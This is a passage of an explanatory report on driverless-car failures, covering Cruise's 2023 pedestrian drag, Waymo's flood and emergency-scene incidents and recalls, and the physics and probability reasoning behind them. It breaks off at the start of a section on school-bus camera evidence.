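The simplest rule, that a robotaxi never moves after a collision, would have prevented the drag. But most collisions do not leave someone under the car, and a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor scrape can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The danger is greater on a fast road than on a city street with a 25 mph limit, such as this one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the pullover as a way to limit both safety risks and disruption.

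Stalled Cruise cars had repeatedly held up traffic in San Francisco, and the city had complained that they obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may also have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the road quickly, though he presents this as a guess about the design, not as something the investigators established.

As a compromise, he proposes that the car stop after any detected collision and wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. The timing in this case supports him. Staff in Arizona were connected to the robotaxi's video and audio within about five seconds, while it was still dragging her. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator reported seeing her on the hood and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". A second saw the car already pulling over. This evidence is second-hand, because Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview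 either operator. If it is accurate, a wait of a few seconds would have let someone who knew that the car had hit a person decide whether it should move. Emergency crews at the scene used the same connection to ask that the car not move until they had freed her.

Waiting for an operator would not always work. The connection can fail, and the operator may find it hard to judge from the cameras whether the space under the car is clear. The software would still need a default for those cases. After an impact with something that might be a person, staying still is the better default on a city street, because a needless stop could block traffic or lead to a low-speed collision, while moving could crush someone.

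### The permits and the recall

When Cruise briefed its regulators the next day, it did not tell them that its car had dragged the pedestrian. It relied on a video to show this, but the video may not have played properly in several meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead officials, though Smith concludes that Cruise did, at some point, intentionally mislead the public. NHTSA found that two of Cruise's written crash reports had left out the dragging, and Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*).

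In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the cars tended to pull over after certain collisions when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) noted that the extra movement could injure someone or cause another crash. Cruise had spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to see when the problem might recur, and it said the search took that long partly because the circumstances were rare.

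Cruise's remedy was an update to the collision detection system. The company stated that with the new software the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. As with Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, this claim came from the company's own test of a scene its engineers had already studied. Cruise installed the update on test cars with a person supervising them, and committed to installing it on the driverless cars before they returned to service. In the recall report, Cruise did not explain how the new version decides that a person may be in front of or under the car, and it left the entry for the cause of the defect blank.

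The recall dealt only with what the car does after a collision. It did not require the software to anticipate that two other road users might collide, or to slow down when one of them had just been hit in the next lane. According to Exponent, the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane contributed to the first impact. A robotaxi with only the recall remedy could therefore still have hit her at 18.6 mph before stopping and staying in place.

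## Why do robotaxis drive into flooded streets?

On 20 April 2026, heavy rain fell on San Antonio, Texas, with 4.42 inches at the airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). That night an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Waymo recovered the car four days later.

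In the Cruise crash, the software lost track of a pedestrian and then misjudged where it had hit her. The San Antonio car did detect the hazard. Waymo wrote in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on a road with a 40 mph limit, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Its perception software had flagged that the water might be too deep to cross, but the planner slowed the car and drove it in.

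The word "potentially" matters because nothing in the filing suggests that the software had a reliable estimate of the water's depth. The planner had to act on uncertain information, and it proceeded as if the water were shallow.

### Recall 26E026

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The filing is dated 6 May, although press reports gave 30 April and the regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gave 1 May. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation automated driving system that could drive without a person. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which it defined narrowly. On higher-speed roads, a car might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

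Waymo left the entry for the cause blank, as Cruise did in 2023. The limit to higher-speed roads suggests that the software treated stopping differently there. A car that stops in a 40 mph lane risks being hit from behind, and Uber's engineers had held back braking in Tempe partly because they feared needless stops. Waymo has not confirmed that it made a similar trade-off.

Waymo applied an interim remedy to its whole fleet on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to bar the cars from driving when and where faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding. According to ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), Waymo said this included "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur". These measures shrink the operational design domain but, as the filing describes them, do not change what a car does if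 it still encounters deep water.

On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and several Waymo cars got into trouble. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. A restriction based on forecasts cannot keep cars out of a flood that was not forecast. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding with a non-weather cause, such as a burst water main, and got no answer.

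NHTSA's reply of 11 May required Waymo to submit an amended filing describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing. Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September. By then, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), it had made its weather alerts react faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. It opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October. Neither Waymo's announcements nor the press coverage up to late November identifies these updates as the final remedy or mentions an amended filing.

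Better detection alone would not fix the fault described in the recall, because the San Antonio car had already detected the water. The update's route adjustments address that fault more directly. Better detection would help in other flooding incidents, including one in Atlanta.

### Cars that drove in and cars that stopped

The San Antonio accident was one of several. All the cases below involve Waymo, but it also had the most chances to encounter a flood because its fleet was the largest, so they are not evidence that its rivals' cars handle water better.

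| Date | Place | What happened | Did the car enter the water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Phoenix | Cars with passengers got stuck in floodwater and needed a tow | Yes |
| Early April 2026 | San Antonio | High water caught a car at a junction | Probably |
| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio | An empty car slowed, drove in and ended up in a creek | Yes |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | An empty car needed recovery | Probably; Waymo said only that it "stopped" |
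| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | A car with a passenger got stuck three times | Yes |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco, Bayshore Boulevard | A disabled car blocked a flooded stretch | Probably |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco, Oak and Cole Streets | A stationary car blocked a flooded junction | Unclear |

The Phoenix case and the earlier San Antonio one come from a San Antonio Express-News story that Government Technology reprinted as *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Nobody was hurt in Phoenix, and Waymo paused service there for three days.

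Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the empty car in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road. But Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which could mean it stopped before the water or in it.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, described a robotaxi ride through a flood in which her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt, and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge in the right lane, while other cars passed easily through shallower water in the left lane.

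The fault in her second flood looks different from the one in the recall. A car that had detected dangerous water should at least have slowed down, as the San Antonio car did. The software either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless. After the storm, Waymo promised to improve the cars' ability to detect and avoid flash floods.

The San Francisco storm of 18 November left more roads blocked than cars submerged. Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain, the most on that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had watched the storm for hours and put fewer cars on the road, but did not suspend its Bay Area service until about 11 a.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets.

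A robotaxi at Oak and Cole Streets stood in the lane with the least water, which other drivers most needed. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) described cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling) to drive through water", including one that idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. One would expect this if Waymo had made its cars more cautious since April, but videos of stationary cars cannot prove it, because they don't show whether the software stopped a car at the water's edge, the water disabled it, or the water rose around it after it had stopped.

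Service resumed the next day. When forecasters predicted more storms and unusually high tides for the following week, Waymo suspended the service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article "Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms" (2026).

### Why depth is hard to sense

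From a car, water on the road ahead looks mostly like whatever it reflects, such as sky, buildings and headlights. Calm water reflects more light at lower angles to its surface, and a car's sensors view the road ahead from a very low angle. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop gently, at 3 m/s². For a camera two metres above the road, still water at that distance reflects about 80% of the light that strikes it at the viewing angle. At 10 metres the share falls to about 30%, but mud in the water can still hide the road, and the car can no longer stop gently from 40 mph.

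Lidar has the same difficulty. Most of each laser pulse reflects off the water away from the car, so the sensor often receives no usable return. For *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) recorded flooded roads around Brisbane, Australia, with a sensor-equipped Renault Zoe. The lidar often failed to return points reliably across most of the water, so they labelled the water in the camera images instead.

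A pulse can also produce a false return by bouncing off the water, hitting a wall or another car, and coming back by the same route. The software calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the wall or car below the road. In *All Weather Perception* (2016), such returns from a wet road made the software estimate the ground as lower than it was. The false depth depends on the objects around the puddle, not on the depth of the water.

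A patch with no lidar returns in the middle of a road is still a useful clue that water is there. Polarising filters on cameras can give another, since reflection changes the polarisation of light. But it is harder to judge whether the water is dangerous than to detect it. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (2017) describes a system that used such filters to detect water at a wide range of distances, including amounts too small to be a hazard to any car. The paper concludes that a practical version would need a way to ignore these, perhaps by estimating depth from how the water's colour changes with viewing angle, but leaves that for later work.

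Recordings of floods are also scarce. Malone and colleagues believe theirs is the first dataset of water on roads to combine camera, lidar and precise position data. It has about 5,340 samples from five places, and its labels mark where the water is but not how deep it is. The human driver went only as close to the floodwater as seemed safe, so a program trained on the dataset would learn mostly from floods viewed from the edge.

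Glen Chou, who studies robotics at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV that robotaxis typically have trouble estimating a puddle's depth precisely, and that people do too.

### What people go by instead

People rarely see the bottom either, so they judge the water's depth by kerbs and parked cars. If the water hides the kerb, it is at least a hand's width deep, and if it reaches halfway up a car's wheels, it is about a foot deep. Where a road dips under a bridge, the water is deepest at the lowest point, even if the edge looks harmless. Drifting branches or ripples round a signpost show a current. How other drivers behave is also a clue, as Knudsen noticed when she watched the traffic in the left lane.

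In *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025) tested a small vision-language model on 654 flood photographs taken by New York residents. The model had to find familiar objects and estimate the water's depth from how much of each was submerged. Its average error was 15.6 cm, which fell to 8.75 cm when the researchers supplied the heights of 63 landmarks, such as the top of a kerb, a car's door handle or an adult's knee. They measured these errors against depths that the residents had reported, which were themselves estimates.

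The researchers acknowledge that the method fails when nothing familiar is in view. On a dark road with no parked cars, a machine or a person may have nothing to measure the water against.

A robotaxi's map records the road's slopes, information that most drivers lack. Because the surface of still water is level, a car that can locate the water's edge on its map can calculate the greatest depth without seeing through the water. If the edge is 50 cm higher than the lowest point of the dip, the water there is 50 cm deep. Researchers could test this kind of method with the dry recordings that Malone and colleagues made at the same five places months later.

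The calculated depth can be wrong. On a 5% slope, misplacing the water's edge by two metres changes the result by 10 cm. Flowing water is not level, and a flood can wash away the road that the map describes. But the map can also show, before it rains, which stretches of road will collect water.

### How little water moves a car

A car floats when the water it pushes aside weighs as much as the car. An electric SUV like the Jaguar I-Pace, the model that Waymo ran in San Antonio, weighs roughly 2.2 tonnes and has a footprint of roughly 9 square metres. It has to push aside 2.2 cubic metres of water, so it floats when the water stands about 24 cm above its underside (2.2 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.24 m). If the underside is 15 cm off the road, the water is then about 40 cm deep, or roughly knee height for a small adult. This calculation treats the car as a flat-bottomed box. A real car may need somewhat deeper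 water, because its wheel arches fill and its cabin slowly leaks.

The car loses grip before it floats. When the water is 12 cm above its underside, buoyancy supports half its weight, so the tyres have about half their grip. At 20 cm, they press on the road with the weight of only 400 kg. If the friction coefficient is 0.4, they can resist a sideways push of about 1,600 newtons. A current of 2 metres per second, a slow jogging pace, pushes on the side of a car 4.7 metres long with about 1,900 newtons (½ × 1,000 × 0.94 m² × 2², with a drag coefficient of 1), so the car slides.

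A car that has lost half its grip in water will float if the water gets just 12 cm deeper. The vision-language model's average error in estimating depth was more than 12 cm without the table of landmarks, and not much less with it. Estimates this rough could be used to distinguish a puddle from a flooded underpass, but not to decide safely whether to cross water near the depth limit.

### Why slowing down was the wrong compromise

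Slowing down is a sensible response to doubt about most hazards, because halving a car's speed cuts the energy of a crash by three-quarters. But the danger of deep water depends mainly on its depth and current, so a car floats as readily at 10 mph as at 30. On a 5% slope, the water gets 12 cm deeper every 2.4 metres. A car at 10 mph covers that distance in about half a second, so it could go from half its grip to none before it had time to stop.

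Slowing down helps if the car does it before reaching the water. A gentle stop takes 53 metres from 40 mph but just over 3 metres from 10 mph, so a slower car can come close enough to see more of the road surface, find the water's edge and watch what other vehicles do. If the water might still be too deep, the car has to stop or turn away. The San Antonio car's software slowed it down but did not make it do either.

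The planner needs a probability that the water is too deep and a penalty for each mistake. Suppose a needless stop has a penalty of 1, for delaying the passenger and the drivers behind, and driving into deep water has a penalty of 10,000, for a wrecked car and possibly a drowned passenger. If the probability of deep water is *p*, driving in has an expected penalty of 10,000 × *p*, so it is the better choice only when *p* is below about 1 in 10,000. If the risk of a rear-end collision made the penalty for stopping 100 times as large, the threshold would still be only about 1 in 100. These penalties are invented, but software that has just flagged the water as potentially untraversable would rarely assign a 99% probability that it is safe.

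Stopping for all water is also unworkable. In heavy rain nearly every street has some, and a fleet that refused to cross it would block the city's roads, including those that ambulances need. This happened on a small scale in San Francisco in November. A lower threshold for stopping prevents more drownings but blocks more lanes, while a better estimate of depth can reduce both drownings and blocked lanes.

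The software also has to judge the depth of the water where the car will stop as carefully as along its route. A car that stops in the shallowest lane blocks the best way through, and one that waits at the bottom of a dip may be caught in rising water. Knudsen's first mishap in Atlanta began when the robotaxi tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded car park.

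## Why do robotaxis block or enter emergency scenes?

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car developers that over several months the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

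*NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* (Chemello, 2026) reports that the letter followed a closed-door meeting between the agency and responders from cities with robotaxis. Morrison didn't say how many incidents there had been or name a company, but *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) calls Waymo his obvious target.

Morrison also rejected the kind of defence that Cruise had used in 2023. Emergency scenes, he wrote, "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", and a car that cannot detect them and respond properly has a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use this term, which appears in the international standard ISO 21448, for a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The San Antonio flood would fit the description too, but emergency scenes differ from floods because responders change the traffic rules,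 and a driver has to work out from their actions where it is still possible to go.

### The Austin shooting and other incidents

At 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, the first 911 call came in about a shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The gunman killed three people and injured 15 others, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. About eight minutes later, an empty Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. An emergency medical commander told city councillors that the ambulance had to take another route, according to The Austin Chronicle.

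Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger near the scene, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A bystander's video shows the car creeping forward without clearing the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way. Both accounts can be true, because a car halfway through a U-turn can block the street.

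A police officer talked to Waymo's staff through the car's speaker, then got in and drove it away. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reported that the blockage lasted more than a minute, and the police said the officer took a few minutes to move the car. The first crews had already reached the victims, within 57 seconds, and the head of the ambulance service did not believe that the blockage had affected any patient. Some viewers of the video pointed out that human drivers in the other lane had not made room either.

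Nobody outside Waymo and a few government offices knows what the car had detected. Waymo gave city and state officials a confidential account and sent no one to the council meeting about the incident in April, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

Empty Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency crews in later incidents. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera video of a Dallas County deputy constable who had to drive away a car that was blocking crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. On 14 September, another car in Austin did not get out of the way of a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its emergency lights on. A hotel guest filmed the standoff. This account comes from *Austin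 Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*, a page on the news aggregator AutoSpies, so it is weaker evidence than the officials' testimony about the March shooting.

Other robotaxis have driven into emergency scenes. In December 2025, a Waymo car drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while police held a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, weaving patrol cars slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while someone cleared the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past them. It briefly used the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), until an officer steered a patrol car into its path, and then it stayed back with the other traffic.

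All of these cars were Waymo's, which again partly reflects the size of its fleet. Two of the incidents happened after Morrison's letter, but without a count of such events, nobody can tell whether they have become more or less frequent.

### Rare for one car, routine for a fleet

Public counts of these incidents are poor. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that Austin's dashboard listed complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars between July 2024 and early March 2026, or roughly two a week. That figure covers every kind of trouble, but only incidents that someone complained about. It also leaves out emergencies that the cars handled well, so it cannot give a failure rate.

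In 2023, Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told a House hearing that driverless cars in San Francisco had blocked police officers and firefighters, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*.

Crash statistics leave out cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything, as Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out. Linda Lim, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is now surveying responders across the country about their encounters with driverless cars. Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS* also invites answers from people who have never encountered one on a call. Including them should reduce the bias toward people who have had encounters, although those with a grievance may still be more likely to respond.

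Good counts are lacking, but a hypothetical example shows how Morrison and the companies might both be right about rarity. Suppose that one trip in 100,000, an invented rate, meets an active emergency scene. Someone who takes two trips a day would meet one about every 137 years on average. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week, a realistic volume for Waymo, would meet about 260 a year. If its software handled 95% of them correctly, it would still fail about 13 times a year.

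Robotaxis may meet emergencies more often than even this arithmetic suggests, because it assumes they come across them at random. The car in Austin was there because someone leaving a club at closing time had ordered a ride, and the nightlife that drew the rider to the district was also why the shooting happened there. People leaving a concert, a fire or a crash may also order cars to the streets that responders need.

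### Cues that are weak one at a time

A developer can train a detector on examples of stop signs because they look much the same everywhere. Emergency scenes vary much more, from a house fire or a shooting to one officer standing by a fallen cable. Drivers recognise them from several cues, none of which is enough alone.

| Cue | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Siren | An emergency vehicle is near, in a certain direction | Where it is going |
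| Flashing lights | Responders are travelling or at work | Whether to pass, wait or turn round |
| Cones or flares | Part of the road is closed | Which side of the line is open |
| Smoke | Something is burning | Whether it has anything to do with the street |
| Hose on the road | Crews are fighting a fire | Whether another lane is usable |
| Person waving | Someone wants traffic to do something | Who they are and which driver they mean |

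Several weak cues can together be strong evidence that responders have closed a street. Suppose that one in every 10,000 streets a car turns into is closed, and that each cue is 20 times as likely in a closed street as in an open one. Each cue then multiplies the odds of a closure by 20. One cue raises the probability to only 0.2%, two to about 4%, three to 44%, and four to 94%. Software that tests each cue against its own threshold could still dismiss all four.

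The calculation wrongly assumes that the cues are independent. A fire engine returning to the station carries hoses and people in helmets, so two or three cues can appear together when there is no emergency scene. A driver tells the cases apart by understanding what the responders are doing. For example, people running towards a building with a hose are at work, while a crew sitting in a parked engine may not be.

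The car can slow down and look for a side street even when the probability is only 4%. As with floodwater, the car has to do this early to benefit, because once it is among the fire engines, it may have no room to turn round.

The traffic break on Interstate 280 had hardly any of the usual cues. It had no cones or signs, and no map could have marked the closed area because it moved with the patrol cars. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind. He did not need to know the name of the manoeuvre to infer that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably wanted drivers to stay back.

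### A gesture outranks a red light

When a police officer directs traffic by hand, drivers have to obey the officer even when this conflicts with signals or lane markings. Austin's first responders told the council that driverless cars usually obey traffic lights but had disregarded officers several times.

To follow a gesture, the software has to find the person, track their arm movements, and decide whether the gesture means stop or go, whether it is meant for this car or the one beside it, and whether the person has the authority to direct traffic. Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who is not an officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer's diversion leads onto a highway where the car may not drive. It seems reasonable to require less proof of authority for "stop" than for "go", because stopping for a stranger usually does little harm and running a red light for one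 can kill. But a prankster could then hold up a car and its passenger.

Waymo's separate check of each path against traffic law makes it harder for a car to follow an officer's gestures. A car waved across the centre line has to break a rule that the checker enforces. Both the planner and the checker must therefore take the gesture into account, but a misread gesture could then switch off the protection when the car needs it.

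A robotaxi can correctly read an officer's signal to stop and still enter the junction, as a Waymo car did in a crash on 8 May 2026. Officers were directing traffic, and one of them signalled to the car to stop. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports from the recall filing that the car stopped completely at the stop line. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

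The car had obeyed the order only while it could detect the person who gave it. The Uber and Cruise crashes involved a similar failure, in which the software lost track of a person's past or presence. Here it lost track of an instruction, which still applies after the officer has walked behind a lorry.

Software could keep the officer's order in force until the officer gives a new one. But officers leave when the signals come back on, sometimes without waving anyone through, and a car that didn't see them go would wait at the line indefinitely. The car needs evidence that the order has ended, such as other drivers following the lights normally. It also needs to distinguish a clear view with no officer in it from a blocked view.

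Waymo started sending out a remedy in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. Waymo filed another recall the same day for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy it had ready was to keep the fleet off freeways.

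### What a siren does and does not tell a car

A car with several microphones can work out a siren's direction from differences in when the sound reaches each one. If two microphones are 1.5 metres apart and the siren is in line with both, the sound reaches the further one about 4.4 milliseconds later (1.5 ÷ 343, the speed of sound in metres per second). The delay falls to about 3.1 milliseconds if the siren is at 45 degrees to that line, and to zero at 90 degrees. A third microphone off the line lets the car tell whether the siren is to the left or the right. In a street between tall buildings, echoes can arrive from the wrong direction.

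But a car that has detected a siren's direction still has to work out how to respond. An ambulance two blocks behind might pass the car, turn off before reaching it, or need the kerb space where the car is about to stop. Drivers usually pull over to the right and stop, which works when the emergency vehicle is going straight past. In Austin in September, the fire engine needed to turn into a driveway, and a car that held its position remained in the way. The car needed to predict the engine's destination from its angle, its speed and the hotel entrance beside it.

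The right response changes again once the emergency vehicle has arrived. Other vehicles should make room for a fire engine that is moving with its siren on. If it is parked across a street with only its lights on, they should usually keep away, and the crew may have placed it there to shield people working behind it. A detector that reports "emergency vehicle" in both cases doesn't give the planner enough information to choose the right response.

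### Why stopping can be the wrong choice

On most streets, an ADS that stops when in doubt delays other drivers only briefly, but at an emergency scene it may delay an ambulance that someone is waiting for.

How much a stopped robotaxi obstructs emergency vehicles depends on where and at what angle it stops. On a street with two lanes, each 3.3 metres wide, a car parked along the kerb takes up about 2 metres and leaves about 4.6 metres, enough for any ambulance. A 4.7-metre-long car stopped across the same street in the middle of a U-turn leaves only 1.9 metres, too little for a typical ambulance, which is more than 2 metres wide. A U-turn can be a good way to leave a scene, but only if the car completes it. Before starting one, the planner would have to account for anything that might interrupt it, such as an approaching ambulance, an officer on foot or a car waiting behind.

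A robotaxi that is slow to recognise an emergency scene can drive into it, as happened in Los Angeles. One that is quick to stop can get in the way, as may have happened in Austin in March. Making the car more cautious reduces the first error but makes the second more likely, as it does with floodwater. Both errors are less likely if the car can retreat, but that often means reversing, crossing a solid line or mounting a kerb, which the software normally avoids. Human drivers do these things when an officer waves them back, and sometimes without being told.

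### Training, telephone lines and electronic orders

Cities have mostly adapted by training their own staff. Austin's ambulance crews practise for driverless cars that do not respond, and a spokesperson said that the officer in March had followed established protocol, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has written a guide to help responders recognise and deal with automated vehicles. The training has worked in that police officers in Austin and Dallas got the cars out of the way, but each time an officer with other urgent work had to drive the car.

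Responders can also talk to the company, by telephone or through the car. California's rules, in force since July 2026, require companies to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds. That would shorten the wait in an incident like the one in Austin, but the software would still have to carry out the remote assistance staff's suggestion in a crowded street before the car was out of the way. Axios expects the companies either to improve the software or to employ more remote staff who can move cars quickly.

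California's electronic orders are more promising because they can take effect before a car arrives. Under the same rules, officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area. An order gives the software information it would otherwise have to infer from smoke and flashing lights. In the illustration above, it would raise the probability of a closed street from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty.

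In Austin, about eight minutes passed between the first emergency call and the Waymo car blocking the ambulance. If a dispatcher had sent such an order in the first five minutes, the company might have cancelled the pickup or moved it a few streets away. But dispatchers were handling calls about a shooting in those minutes, and someone has to draw the boundary, send it to every company with cars nearby and widen it as the scene grows. Cars already inside the boundary also have to drive out past the vehicles coming in.

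Orders suit a fixed scene that lasts long enough to draw on a map. California's rules had been in force for four months when the November traffic break took place there, but the car still tried to pass. A closure that moves along a freeway with the patrol cars is hard to map in advance, and the Highway Patrol said afterward that it had not communicated with Waymo about the traffic break. In moving closures, and in the first minutes of any other scene, the car still has to interpret the road on its own.

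EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas's new rules require a licence and an emergency response plan, and strengthen oversight. These rules regulate the companies more than what happens at individual scenes. A plan helps if it specifies who will answer and who may move the car, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising a fire engine that is trying to turn, as in the September standoff.

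### Pressure from Washington

Morrison asked the developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to address serious safety problems. He noted that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail. The equivalent penalty for a company is unclear. When Axios reported on the letter in mid-July, the agency had not opened a formal investigation, though it often does so over similar concerns. Waymo declined to comment to Axios. The developers do not appear to have published what they told the agency.

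NHTSA is also writing the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles and its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Streetsblog USA argues that the standards should cover exceptional situations. Under its proposal, manufacturers would have to list the conditions in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, demonstrate what the car does in each, and show what happens when its confidence drops. Authorised people would have a reliable way to override the car, and remote helpers would have limited powers, with a record kept of how they use them.

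This proposal is practical for conditions that a manufacturer can list. Testing the car's response to falling confidence is harder, because the car has to detect that it can't handle the situation. In the crash on 8 May, the junction looked clear, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software's confidence was low.

Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wants to go further than new standards and take driverless cars that cannot handle flashing lights and sirens off the road until their makers prove the cars can. That would prevent the blockages, but it would also remove the cars from ordinary trips, on which they may be safer than the drivers who would replace them. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends largely on how often they fail at emergencies and how much harm results, and the complaint counts don't measure either.

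The evidence that software updates work is also thin. Waymo's remedy for hand signals reached the last cars only on 6 November, and no independent test of it has appeared. A related case, the school bus recall of December 2025, gives reason for caution. There too, cars stopped correctly but set off too early, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 9 November 2026 the agency began to examine whether that fix was adequate, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

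## Does fixing one situation at a time work?

Camera footage from Austin's school buses is the best available evidence on whether a company can remove a known fault from its cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. The cameras filmed Waymo's cars before, during and after a software repair, independently of the company. No comparable record has appeared for floods or police hand signals.

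### Why the cars set off too early

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a small stop sign, called a stop arm, from its side. Other drivers must stop until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped bus and halted. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

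In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped for school buses but then drove on. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

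Waymo didn't describe the faulty predictions. The software may have forecast that the bus was about to pull out, which would make a car waiting in front of it look like an obstruction.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in cars passing buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next scheduled release. The update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event Waymo knew of. Updated cars no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a bus with its signals on. Waymo decided on the formal recall on 2 December, after finishing the repair. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

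### What the cameras recorded

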